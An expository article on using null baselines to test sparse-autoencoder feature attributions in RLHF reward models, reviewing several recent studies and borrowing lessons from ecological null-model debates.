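# Null baselines for feature-level attribution in reward models

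## Reward models, features and the need for a null comparison

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers train it on human preferences and then use it to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores well. If long answers full of bullet points score well, the chatbot will learn to write them. Researchers therefore want to know what raises the score. Feature-level attribution is one way to find out. It splits the reward model's internal state into thousands of candidate "features" and assigns each a share of the score. A null baseline checks that procedure by running the same analysis on a version of the system in which there is nothing to find.

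### How a reward model turns preferences into scores

The starting point is an ordinary language model, the base model. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every token it computes a hidden state, a vector h of some thousands of numbers from which its last layer predicts the next token. Engineers take that last layer away and fit a reward head instead. This is a linear layer with one weight vector w_r and one constant b, and it reads the hidden state at the final token of the response:

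r = w_r · h + b

The dot means: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the products.

Nobody has a stock of responses with correct scores attached, so the training data are preference pairs, two responses to one prompt of which a person chose one and rejected the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual way to learn scores from such pairs, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The reward margin is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one, and the model converts it into a probability that a judge would prefer the chosen response:

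P = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, −log P, averaged over all pairs. If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the margin is 1.5, P is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were reversed, P would be about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70, and training would adjust the scores much more strongly.

The loss depends only on the margin, so rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same probability of 0.82. The constant added to both rewards may even differ from prompt to prompt without changing any probability, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so a raw score is not an absolute measure of quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, given enough comparisons, the learned reward approaches the true one, but only up to an additive constant.

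A feature that is active whenever the prompt is about chemistry may add a lot to the reward of both responses, but it will not affect which one wins because its contributions cancel in the margin between the two rewards. An attribution on single responses would still rank it near the top.

Everything here depends on the reward head computing a single score per response from one hidden state. The algebra would need to be redone for outcome reward models, which give a probability of correctness at every token, and for process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning.

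### Sparse autoencoders and the feature's share of the reward

The coordinates of a hidden state are hard to interpret one at a time, since a single coordinate often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis: networks represent more concepts than they have coordinates, by giving each concept a direction in the space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such directions. Its encoder computes from h a long list of activations f_i, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds h as a weighted sum,

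h ≈ Σ f_i d_i + b_dec

where each d_i is a fixed direction and b_dec a constant vector. Training makes the rebuilt vector as close as possible to h, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of non-zero activations small. A feature is one direction d_i together with its activation on each input, and the full set of directions is the dictionary.

Dictionaries are large; in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for a small language model and 131,072 for a larger one, with target sparsities of 80 to 320 active features at a time. The standard training objective favours close reconstruction from few features and includes nothing about human concepts or reward. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether a given direction corresponds to a concept.

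Because the reward head is linear, the sum passes straight through it:

r ≈ Σ f_i (w_r · d_i) + w_r · b_dec + b

Nadaf (2026, *reward-lens*) and Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026, *IR³*) both arrive at this formula. *reward-lens* is a software library for studying reward models, and *IR³* is a method for finding and repairing flaws in learned rewards. The term f_i (w_r · d_i) is the feature's attribution score for that response. The factor w_r · d_i is the change in reward per unit of activation and is the same for every input. The last two terms are constants, so they cancel in any margin.

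The formula is approximate (≈) because the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct also passes through the head, and its contribution to the reward isn't assigned to any feature. To keep this unassigned part small, Beigi and colleagues add a term to the SAE's training loss that specifically penalises reconstruction errors along w_r. The formula also assumes that the SAE is trained on the hidden state that the head reads. For an SAE on an earlier layer, w_r · d_i omits the effect of the later layers.

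In a toy case small enough to work by hand, the hidden state has two coordinates, w_r = (2, 1), and all constants are zero. The dictionary holds three features: "shows its working" with direction (1, 0), "politeness" with direction (0, 1), and "unsupported claims" with direction (−0.6, −0.8). The products w_r · d_i are 2, 1 and −2. The activations below are invented to give the earlier rewards of 2.0 and 0.5.

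| Feature | w_r · d_i | Activation, chosen | Share of reward, chosen | Activation, rejected | Share of reward, rejected | Share of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows its working | 2 | 1.00 | +2.0 | 0.50 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Politeness | 1 | 0.50 | +0.5 | 1.00 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Unsupported claims | −2 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Total | | | 2.0 | | 0.5 | 1.5 |

For the chosen response alone, working accounts for nearly all of the reward, while politeness raises it a little and unsupported claims lower it a little. When the two responses are compared, unsupported claims tie for the largest contribution to the difference in reward, because the rejected response has more of them. Although politeness always raises the reward, it counts against the chosen response in this comparison because the rejected one is politer.

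The first two directions alone can reproduce both hidden states in this example. The chosen response's hidden state, (0.85, 0.30), is 0.85 of "shows its working" plus 0.30 of "politeness", and the rejected response's, (0.05, 0.40), is 0.05 of the first plus 0.40 of the second. With this two-feature dictionary, the rewards are still exactly 2.0 and 0.5, but the margin splits into +1.6 for "shows its working" and −0.1 for "politeness", with no share for unsupported claims. Any dictionary that reconstructs the hidden states well will give shares that add up to the reward, so a correct total is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

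A component's share of the reward can also differ from its ablation effect, which is the change in reward when one removes the component and runs the model again. The two are equal for a feature of the final hidden state, because nothing lies between the feature and the head, but they can differ in earlier layers. Nadaf compared the attribution of whole attention and feed-forward blocks, rather than SAE features, with the effect of swapping their activations between the two responses. The average rank correlation was −0.256 in one reward model and −0.027 in another. The comparison used one preference pair per category, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they show no sign that attribution tracks causal importance.

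### Why there is always a top feature

When many features are ranked by attribution score, the top score can be large by chance. Suppose no feature is related to the reward, and each score, divided by its standard error, is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The largest of 16,384 such draws is typically about 3.9, a value that a single draw would reach about once in 20,000 tries. With 65,536 features, the largest is typically about 4.3. Anyone who saw only the top score would think it was overwhelming evidence. Real features are correlated, so these figures are rough, but the dictionary sizes are realistic.

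*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a demonstration on a real architecture. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that apparently responded to photographs of people. The error arose because the analysis tested a great many locations without correcting for their number. The AI version sets all the weights of BERT, an early language model, to random values, feeds it 300 sentences from film reviews, and correlates the main components of each layer's activations with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations pass the conventional 5% threshold. According to the paper, a correction for multiple comparisons should remove those, and the harder cases are those where an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than the same effect in a randomized network.

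A feature that matters only by accident can still get a sensible label. Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active and asking a person or a language model what they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) applied this method to random directions in BERT's final layer. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for 25 of the model's own coordinates and in 82% of those for 33 random directions, but in only 14% of 29 sets of randomly picked sentences. The low rate for random sentences shows that annotators were not simply seeing patterns everywhere. Sentences that lie far out along almost any direction do resemble one another, but this is little evidence that the model uses that direction.

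Language models can invent patterns in random data, which is a weakness when they are used to label features. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) asked five models to explain the regularity in series of random numbers. On average, about 27% of answers gave a valid rule or said that the series was random, with 52% for the best model and 0% for the worst. Most of the other answers were invented rules. Those models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and number series are not text, so the rate may be quite different for a current model labelling features. But the set-up is uncomfortably similar, because the prompt asked for "the regularity", much as a labelling prompt asks for the common pattern.

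Feature comparisons can mislead for reasons other than chance. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features to compare 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning, and the high-reward ones are also longer. A feature that only tracks length would separate the two groups, and would do so again in a new sample. Length is a confound here, meaning a property that is associated with both the feature and the reward and can explain the link between them.

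### What people do with the lists

These problems matter more because researchers are starting to use the lists to change reward models. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) rank SAE features by how strongly and steadily they respond to Markdown formatting, then set the top ten to zero while the reward model runs. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy on the hard part of a benchmark by 7.3 points on average. That is decent evidence for the edit as a whole, but not for each of the ten features. Beigi and colleagues flag features that seem to reward padding or needless refusals, have a language model label them, subtract their contribution from the reward, and retrain the chatbot on the adjusted reward.

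*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model whose head takes SAE features directly as input, so an operator can turn a single preference up or down by changing one weight. *SAFER* (2025) uses the features rated most relevant to safety to guide the poisoning or cleaning of preference data.

An auditor who trusts a mistaken attribution may approve a reward model that still favors length. An engineer misled by such an attribution who deletes the wrong feature removes a legitimate part of the signal, and the error carries over to the chatbot trained on the edited reward.

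### Comparing against a system with nothing to find

The remedy is to measure how good the list would have looked without the claimed relation. A null baseline does this by repeating the analysis on a version of the system in which that relation has been destroyed. A test statistic summarizes each result as a single number, computed the same way on real and null data. One example is the largest average share of the margin that any feature in the dictionary gets over 1,000 preference pairs. Running the null baseline many times, with fresh randomness each time, gives a spread of values for the statistic, called the null distribution.

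The p-value is roughly the share of null runs that do at least as well as the real one. Suppose the top feature's average share is 0.9. If 6 of 200 null runs produce a top feature with 0.9 or more, the p-value is about 0.03, and the null rarely matches the real result. If 90 of them do, it is about 0.45, and the analysis often produces such a result even under the null. The top feature in each null run is also selected from the whole dictionary, so the comparison already allows for the dictionary's size. A p-value of 0.03 means that this particular null would rarely produce a value so high, though a different null might do so easily. It does not mean that the feature has a 3% chance of being spurious.

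Four kinds of null baseline cover most of the ways an attribution in a reward model could arise without the claimed relation. A random dictionary, such as those Korznikov and colleagues built by freezing parts of an SAE at random values, keeps the reward model and the data and tests whether the learned features do better than arbitrary ones. A randomized reward head keeps the hidden states and the dictionary but replaces w_r with a random vector, or with one learned from shuffled preferences, to test whether the result depends on what this head learned. Shuffling the activations or the preference labels keeps every component and breaks only the link between a feature's activity and the corresponding response or human choice. An untrained model keeps the architecture but has some or all weights at random initial values, which shows how much of the result comes from the architecture and the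 text alone. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs on such models often get label-quality scores close to those of SAEs on trained models. Their experiments, like those of Korznikov and colleagues, used ordinary language models with no reward head.

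## Stating the claim and choosing the score to test

Before building a null baseline, a researcher has to specify which relation it will break. The claim "the politeness feature drives the reward" is too vague for this, because it could mean that people tend to choose polite responses or that the model would score responses differently if the feature were removed. These two claims need different scores, and a null that suits one can be useless for the other.

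### Five claims and a statistic for each

Here f_i⁺ and f_i⁻ are the activations of feature i on the chosen and rejected responses of a pair, and every mean is over the pairs in the test data.

| Claim | Test statistic | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Difference: the feature is more active, or less active, on chosen responses | mean(f_i⁺ − f_i⁻), divided by its standard error | Activations and preference labels |
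| Alignment: the feature's direction points along the reward head | Cosine of the angle between d_i and w_r | Weights only |
| Contribution: the feature adds to the reward margin | mean(f_i⁺ − f_i⁻) × (w_r · d_i) | Activations, preference labels and the reward head |
| Removal: the margin changes when the feature is gone | mean(margin − margin with f_i set to zero) | New runs of the model |
| Label: the verbal description is right | Correlation between the activations that the label predicts and the real ones, on new text | A person or a language model to make the predictions |

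The contribution, which again assumes a feature of the final hidden state, is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero, however large the other is. In the earlier toy case, the reward head is w_r = (2, 1). For a feature with direction (1, −2), w_r · d_i is 2 − 2 = 0, so the feature could be ten times as active on chosen responses as on rejected ones without changing the reward. A feature with direction (2, 1) is perfectly aligned with the head, but it adds nothing to the margin if it is equally active on both responses.

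Alignment should be measured as a cosine because the length of d_i is arbitrary. Doubling d_i and halving the activation doubles w_r · d_i but leaves the SAE's output and the feature's contribution unchanged.

Researchers easily move from claims about a feature's coefficient to claims about its contribution. *IR³*, for instance, describes the coefficient w_r · d_i as each feature's "universal contribution". But the coefficient is only a rate per unit of activation, so a feature with a large coefficient contributes almost nothing if it almost never fires.

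### Features that differ between chosen and rejected responses

*SAFER* ranks features by difference alone. The researchers trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs and then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on hidden states three quarters of the way through the network. For each feature they added up the activations at the last token of every sentence, once over all chosen responses (h_i⁺) and once over all rejected ones (h_i⁻), and computed

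s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. They took the 100 features with the largest |s_i| and 100 random features of the same SAE, and had the language model GPT-4o rate each for relevance to safety on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings in the top group cluster near 5, while those in the random group spread over the scale.

This is a proper control for the claim that features differing most on safety data are more often about safety than other features in the dictionary. It is much weaker evidence about the reward, because s_i does not use the vector w_r or the reward model's scores, and the chosen and rejected labels come from the dataset. Since the pairs were collected to differ in safety, an SAE on the base model, which was not trained on preferences, might well produce a similar list.

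The score also responds to length, because it adds activations up without dividing by the number of sentences. Suppose that chosen responses have 20% fewer sentences, which is not far-fetched when the safe answer is often a short refusal, and that a feature fires at the same rate per sentence in both groups. Set h_i⁻ to 1, so that h_i⁺ is 0.8 and their sum is 1.8. For a feature of average activity, C is also 1.8, and

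s_i = (0.8 − 1) / (1.8 + 1.8) ≈ −0.06

C hardly affects the score of a very active feature, which approaches −0.2 / 1.8, or about −0.11. The score of a rare feature stays close to zero. None of these features is related to which response people chose. The top feature in *SAFER*, number 1472, has a score of 0.59, which a length gap of this size could not produce. The risk that the gap explains a score is greater further down the list, where true differences are smaller. Dividing each sum by the number of sentences would remove the problem.

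The constant C sensibly keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores on little data, but it also caps each feature's score according to its activity. A feature with a tenth of the average activity cannot score above 0.09, even if it fires only on chosen responses, and a feature with average activity cannot score above 0.5. Ranking by |s_i| therefore partly ranks features by activity, and a rare feature that separates the two groups perfectly will not appear near the top.

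In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use a simpler score, the share of chosen responses on which a feature is active minus the share of rejected responses on which it is active. They look only at the last token of each response, so a feature doesn't get more chances to be active in a longer response. They keep the 128 features with the highest scores and the 128 with the lowest, project the hidden state onto those 256 feature directions, and train a small network on the projections to predict preferences. They also ran a random control, which is rare in this literature. The accuracies below, in percent, are for the language model Gemma-2-9B on three preference datasets.

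| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Projections onto the selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| The whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Carefully chosen directions improve accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points over random ones. With test sets of about 1,000 pairs, a gap of 1.4 points is only slightly more than one standard error if the two accuracies are treated as independent. Comparing the two networks pair by pair could give a more sensitive test. The paper reports a single figure for random directions on each dataset, with no spread over repeated draws, and does not specify whether these were random members of the dictionary or random vectors. Either way, most of the accuracy evidently comes from the hidden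 state, and 256 arbitrary projections preserve much of its information. The activations of the selected features do no better than random projections.

The control also tests 256 directions together, so it cannot support a claim about any one of them. Sun and colleagues point out that *SparseRM* builds a new reward model instead of examining an existing one. Before the small network was trained, there was no reward head for a feature to align with.

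Difference scores have another weakness when researchers select and test features on the same data. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* reports a silhouette score, which measures how cleanly two groups separate and has a maximum of 1. The score is 0.79 on the selected features and 0.005 on the whole dictionary. The features were chosen because they separate these same examples, so a high score was almost guaranteed. An SAE trained without the reward scored 0.01 and had no separating features. The paper attributes the 0.79 to fitting the sample.

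### Alignment and contribution

SARM, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built on SAE features, is the clearest example of an attribution that includes the head. They put an SAE encoder halfway through a Llama-3 language model, discarded the later layers, and trained a head with one weight w_i for each feature. The reward is the sum of each feature's activation times its weight, so each feature's contribution is exact, with no reconstruction error or later layers between the features and the reward.

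As evidence that the features make sense, the paper presents examples with their weights and labels written by GPT-4o. Two with positive weights are "calculations and programming" (+0.00080) and "ethical considerations" (+0.00071), and two with negative weights are "derogatory and offensive" (−0.00083) and "harmful actions and advice" (−0.00088). All four signs are what one would hope for, but that would happen by chance one time in 16 even if nobody had picked the examples, and an SAE of this size has tens of thousands of features to pick from. The paper also doesn't give the distribution of the other weights, so readers can't tell whether 0.0008 is large. Moreover, a weight is only the change in reward per unit of activation. A feature's contribution would be its weight multiplied by the average difference in its activation between chosen and rejected responses.

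Zhang and colleagues then tried to steer the model. They used *SAFER*'s method to find the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. On a benchmark, rewards for chosen responses to safety prompts went up, and the other rewards hardly changed.

Most of this follows from the set-up. Changing a feature's weight can alter the reward only where the feature is active, and the researchers picked this feature because it was active on chosen safety responses. Any other feature with a positive weight and a similar pattern of activity should give the same result, so such a feature would have been the right comparison. The paper compares the trained encoder with a random one, but only on the accuracy of the whole model.

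### What happens when a feature is removed

Removing features one at a time is expensive because every removal needs new runs of the model. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates the effect of removal from a gradient:

change in reward ≈ −f_i × (∂r/∂f_i)

The gradient ∂r/∂f_i is the rate at which the reward changes with the feature's activation. At the final hidden state it equals w_r · d_i, so the estimate exactly equals the feature's contribution. At earlier layers the estimate is approximate, and it can be poor where the later layers are strongly non-linear.

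In 2024, researchers used this estimate to filter features in a 7-billion-parameter reward model, after training SAEs with 32,000 features on each of six layers. They estimated every feature's effect, kept the 300 that looked most important, and removed those one at a time to measure the true change in reward. Features for web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know" lowered the reward, while features for "Thank you. No problem!" and for conceding that the user is right raised it. In one pair, removing the "I don't know" feature raised the chosen response's reward from 4.79 to 6.02 and did not change the reward of the rejected response, where the feature was inactive.

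They then wrote new responses with and without each pattern. A correct answer about the capital of France scored higher when it came with a gratuitous "Thank you. No problem!". This is better evidence than most studies offer because the text was written specifically for the test. However, removing one feature, or even several together, usually closed only part of the reward gap. For web addresses, removing the top five features was not enough to close it. The search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward differences, out of roughly 155,000, so it provides little evidence about ordinary pairs.

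A commenter asked whether the SAE had been necessary, since one could read some high-scoring responses, guess that thanking people raises the score, and add a "thank you" to check. The lead researcher expected SAE features to do better but had not run the comparison. Reading responses might turn up the same biases with less work, which would make the features redundant as a tool but no less real. A null baseline instead tests whether the features' effects are larger than those of arbitrary directions, and the study did not test that either.

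Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, show why the second comparison is needed. They worked with small language models after reinforcement learning, not with reward models, and took the reward from a word list that rates how positive each word is. They then set to zero the SAE features that GPT-4 judged relevant to the task. The average reward for completions fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third.

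Setting any group of features to zero does some damage to a language model, and damaged text may well be less positive. Without the same experiment on an equal number of random features, we can't tell whether the drop of 0.11 is specific to the features removed. The researchers did find that these features fired more often than average on strongly positive inputs, 19.0% of the time against 9.1% for the average feature in the first model, with larger ratios in the other two. That supports the difference claim but not the removal claim.

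*SAFER* has the same gap. The researchers multiplied the activation of feature 3389, which GPT-4o linked to refusals and the discouragement of violence, by five. The reward of the chosen response rose by an average of 1.04 on 20 safety pairs and 0.02 on 20 general chat pairs. They read the contrast as a sign that the feature is specific to safety, but any feature that is inactive on chat would leave chat rewards unchanged, because five times zero is zero. The rise of 1.04 is the informative number, and it needs to be compared with the results for other features that are equally active on safety responses.

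Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) ran the largest removal experiment on reward models in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, using single neurons instead of SAE features. On 500 benchmark examples, they computed the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and five surface properties, such as response length and the number of exclamation marks. They then fixed the neurons with the highest and lowest correlations at their median values. These were about 21,500 neurons in a 2-billion-parameter reward model called GRM and 1,900 in a larger one called FsfairX. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose only slightly, from 88.96% to 89.13% in GRM and from 86.68% to 86.80% in FsfairX.

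The researchers compared their method with the unmodified models, a simple penalty on length, and a regression that corrects for length. They did not test randomly chosen neurons. GRM has about 1.25 million neurons, and for length they selected the top 5,000. If no neuron were related to length, and the correlations came from 500 independent responses, the top 5,000 would still all have correlations above about 0.12. Some of the selected neurons are probably there by chance.

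Shinoda and colleagues' follow-up separates correlation from effect rather well. They had each reward model pick the best and worst of several responses to each of a large set of prompts, and counted how often the best was longer than the worst. In GRM, the share fell from 54.9% to 51.7% after the intervention. In FsfairX, it went from 63.2% to 63.4%, so fixing the neurons most correlated with length and the other properties did not reduce the preference for length. The researchers suggest that they edited too few neurons in that model, which is plausible. GRM's stable accuracy suggests that its fall isn't just the result of damage, but a control that disturbs 21,500 randomly chosen neurons would take little compute and would show whether the share moves towards 50% whichever neurons are disturbed.

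### Attribution and patching in *reward-lens*

Nadaf's evidence that attribution and causal effect can differ concerns whole blocks of the network, not SAE features. Both reward models in the study, Skywork and ArmoRM, have 32 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, for a total of 64 components. Each component adds a vector to the hidden state, and its attribution is the part of that vector along w_r. To measure causal effect, Nadaf ran the model on the chosen response, replaced one component's output with its output on the rejected response, and recorded the change in reward. He then ranked the 64 components by the absolute size of each measure and correlated the two rankings.

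| Category of the pair | Rank correlation in Skywork (p-value) | Rank correlation in ArmoRM (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (0.0002) | −0.282 (0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (0.042) | +0.125 (0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (0.598) | +0.075 (0.556) |

The averages given earlier, −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, were calculated from these figures. Each figure comes from a single preference pair, the first in its category, probably because patching all 64 components takes about half an hour per pair, against ten seconds for attribution. The p-values treat the 64 components as independent observations and cannot show whether another pair would give the same result. For ArmoRM, Nadaf also approximated w_r as the plain average of 19 objective directions, although the model's head combines them with weights that depend on the prompt.

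On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the feed-forward blocks of the last three layers rank highest by attribution, with 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward, but their patching effects are close to zero. The feed-forward block of the first layer ranks highest by patching, at 30.31.

Nadaf's explanation is redundancy. Suppose an early component, E, detects that a response is polite. A later component, A, reads this and adds 2 to the reward. A third component, B, comes after A and adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 2 when E has detected politeness. In a normal run, A's attribution is 2, while E and B have 0. If A is removed, B adds the 2 instead, so A's ablation effect is zero. Removing E lowers the reward by 2. Attribution therefore ranks A first, while ablation ranks E first. Both rankings are correct, because attribution measures what a component adds directly to the reward and ablation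 measures how the reward changes when the component is removed.

Redundancy cannot fully explain the result for the last feed-forward block. Only a normalisation step and the head come after it, so no later block can compensate for a change in its output. The patching procedure is another possible explanation. The two responses usually differ in length, and Nadaf's code copies activations only at positions that both share. If the chosen response is longer, its final token keeps its original activations. The head reads only that token, so patching the last block would have no effect, however much the block contributes.

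The early-layer figures are doubtful too. Replacing the first block's output with that from another text gives the rest of the network a mixture of two responses. The resulting change of 30.31 is nearly five times the average margin of 6.4 on Skywork's helpfulness pairs, which looks more like disruption to the network than the loss of a preference. The study is therefore a good warning against reporting an attribution as a causal effect, but it does not establish that patching gave the better ranking. Nobody has yet published the same comparison for SAE features in a reward model, and Nadaf lists the SAE analysis as future work.

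### Whether the label is right

A feature can pass every numerical test and still have a misleading label. To check a label, researchers usually have a language model use it to predict how active the feature will be on each token of some text, then correlate the predictions with the real activations.

The choice of text affects both the labels that features receive and whether a test can catch a wrong label. In an early forum post on their project, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues took a small language model that they had trained to write positive film reviews and had GPT-4 label 50 of its features. Opinions or reviews of films appeared in 21 of those labels, but also in 13 of 50 labels for the base model. The difference is less than two standard errors, so the 21 labels are not clear evidence of the training's effect. They attributed the film labels to the text, because they had collected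 the activations only on film reviews. A correlation test on more film reviews would not have exposed the problem, since "negative opinions" and "negative opinions of films" predict the same activations there. Deciding between the two labels requires text on which their predictions differ.

In *SAFER*'s examples, some feature labels contradict the scores. A positive s_i is supposed to mark safe behaviour, but the top feature, at +0.59, is labelled as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Feature 11702 is listed among the unsafe features, but GPT-4o's explanation of it describes avoiding harm and promoting respect. Both features probably respond to the topic of harm, whether the response goes along with a request or refuses it. The ratings could not have revealed this, because the top rating covers "unsafe content or refusal".

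In SARM, one of the three sample texts for the "ethical considerations" feature is a stock closing line that invites further questions. If the feature mostly detects polite endings, its positive weight is a bias to remove. An auditor could add such a line to responses with no ethical content and check whether the feature activates.

### Settling on one score

The right claim depends on how someone will use the answer. A difference score is enough to find out what annotators favoured, and the reward model is hardly needed. Editing a reward model requires the removal claim, and also the label claim if people will choose the edits by reading labels.

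For an audit of an existing reward model, the best default score is probably a feature's contribution to the margin at the final hidden state, measured on pairs not used to select the features. This score includes the reward head, does not depend on how the SAE scales its directions, and equals the effect on the margin of removing the feature at that layer. Once the activations are stored, testing a new reward head or a new shuffle of the labels takes only multiplication, so hundreds of null runs are practical. For features in earlier layers, an auditor can use attribution patching to make a shortlist and then test it with real ablations, as in the 2024 study. Each null run then has to repeat both steps, because the best 300 of 32,000 features will score highly under the null as well.

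Before the first run, the written claim should state the direction of the effect, since "raises the margin" calls for a one-sided test and "changes the margin" for a two-sided one. It should also state whether the researcher named the feature in advance or will pick the one with the highest score, because this determines the null comparison. The score of a feature named in advance is compared with that feature's own scores under the null. If the feature is picked for having the highest score, that score has to be compared with the highest score in each null list.

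## Deciding what a null should keep and destroy: lessons from ecology and neuroscience

Once the claim and its score are fixed, the researcher should choose a null that destroys only the claimed mechanism and keeps everything else that could produce the result. If the claim is that a reward model rewards politeness, the null has to break the link between politeness and reward. It should preserve response length, how often each feature fires, and anything else that could put the politeness feature at the top of the ranking without that link.

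A null that shuffles everything is easier to build, but beating it shows only that the data have some structure, which nobody doubted. *Research frontiers in null model analysis* (Gotelli, 2001) makes this point about ecology, where the null hypothesis allows nature to have structure but holds that this structure is random with respect to the mechanism under test. Ecologists have argued since the 1970s about how to apply this rule, and neuroscientists have developed versions of it for data that more closely resemble hidden states.

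### Whether birds avoid each other

In 1975 the ecologist Jared Diamond described bird species in the Bismarck Archipelago, off New Guinea, that never lived on the same island. He argued that this pattern, which ecologists call a checkerboard, reflected rules about which species can live together, with competition as the main suspected cause. Four years later Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied that some species will never share an island just by chance. They took tables with a row for each species, a column for each island and a 1 wherever the species occurs, and shuffled them. Every shuffle kept the row totals (how many islands each species lives on) and the column totals (how many species each island has). Many of the real tables resembled the shuffled ones, so Connor and Simberloff concluded that nobody could infer Diamond's rules from such patterns. The dispute was still going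 more than 20 years later, when *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns* (Gotelli, 2000) compared the competing methods.

Much of the argument was about what a shuffle should hold fixed, and two species are enough to show why it matters. Species A lives on 3 islands, species B lives on 4, and they share 1. A checkerboard unit is a pair of islands of which one has only A and the other only B. A has 3 − 1 = 2 islands to itself and B has 4 − 1 = 3, so the number of units is

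(3 − 1)(4 − 1) = 6

The C-score, which Stone and Roberts proposed in 1990, is the average of this count over all pairs of species. A high C-score means that species tend to live apart.

Whether 6 is high depends on the shuffle. Suppose the archipelago has ten islands, and the shuffle keeps the row totals but treats all islands alike. A then lands on 3 islands at random and B on 4. They share no island with probability 1/6, which gives 12 units, and exactly one with probability 1/2, which gives 6. The shuffle therefore yields 6 or more units two times in three, so the observed 6 looks unremarkable.

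Now suppose that the four islands with neither species are bare rocks where no bird could live. A and B must then share at least one of the six habitable islands, and they share exactly one in only 20% of random placements. The average is 2.4 units, and the maximum is 6. The first shuffle put birds on bare rocks, which made the species' separation look more likely by chance than it was.

Keeping the exact column totals as well is too restrictive in this tiny case. One island has two species, five have one and four have none. In any table with those column totals, the two birds share exactly one island, so every shuffle gives 6 units and the p-value is 1. Larger tables leave room to rearrange the entries, but the problem can still arise if the statistic depends only on what the null keeps. Gotelli's comparison includes such a statistic, the variance ratio, which measures how much the number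 of species varies between sites. It depends only on the row and column totals, so a shuffle that keeps both returns the same value every time. Shuffling preference labels to test a feature's alignment with the reward head would have the same problem, because the cosine between them uses only weights and would be identical in every null run.

### What happens when a shuffle ignores the totals

Gotelli compared nine ways of shuffling a table whose rows are species and whose columns are islands. Each shuffle could make the row totals equal on average, match them on average to those in the real table, or keep them exactly, and it could treat the column totals in the same three ways. He used a table of 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands to generate 100 random tables by each of four recipes, none of which included interactions between species. He then compared every random table with 1,000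 shuffles of each kind and counted the significant results. He allowed 5% in each tail, so about 10% of the tables should have been significant by chance. The percentages of tables that were significant for the C-score were as follows.

| | Islands equal on average | Column totals kept on average | Column totals kept exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species equal on average | 76 | 73 | 77 |
| Row totals kept on average | 73 | 56 | 76 |
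| Row totals kept exactly | 8 | 27 | 10 |

Keeping the exact row totals matters far more than how the shuffle treats the columns, partly because of how the C-score is calculated. For a given number of occurrences, the products that make up the score tend to be largest when all species are equally common, so a shuffle that evens out how common the species are raises the C-score expected by chance.

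The choice of null can reverse a conclusion. The real finch table has a C-score of 3.79. When Gotelli scattered the occurrences over the whole table, the average score was 7.21, which would suggest that finch species tend to occur together. The average was 2.93 when he kept the row totals and treated all islands alike, and 2.75 when he kept both row and column totals. The real score is significantly higher than expected under either of these last two nulls (p < 0.001), so the species appear to avoid each other.

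The right treatment of the columns depends on how the data came about. Gotelli's second example is a table of ants caught in 25 identical traps in a Virginia field, 13 of which caught nothing. In a uniform field, a trap is probably empty by chance, so the null should be free to fill it. A null that keeps the row totals and treats all traps alike has an average C-score of 2.15, close to the real score of 2.07. A null that fills traps in proportion to their real catch never puts an ant in a trap that caught nothing. Its average is only 1.67, which makes the ants seem to avoid each other (p = 0.007). This null wrongly treats usable traps as uninhabitable, the reverse of the mistake with the bare rocks.

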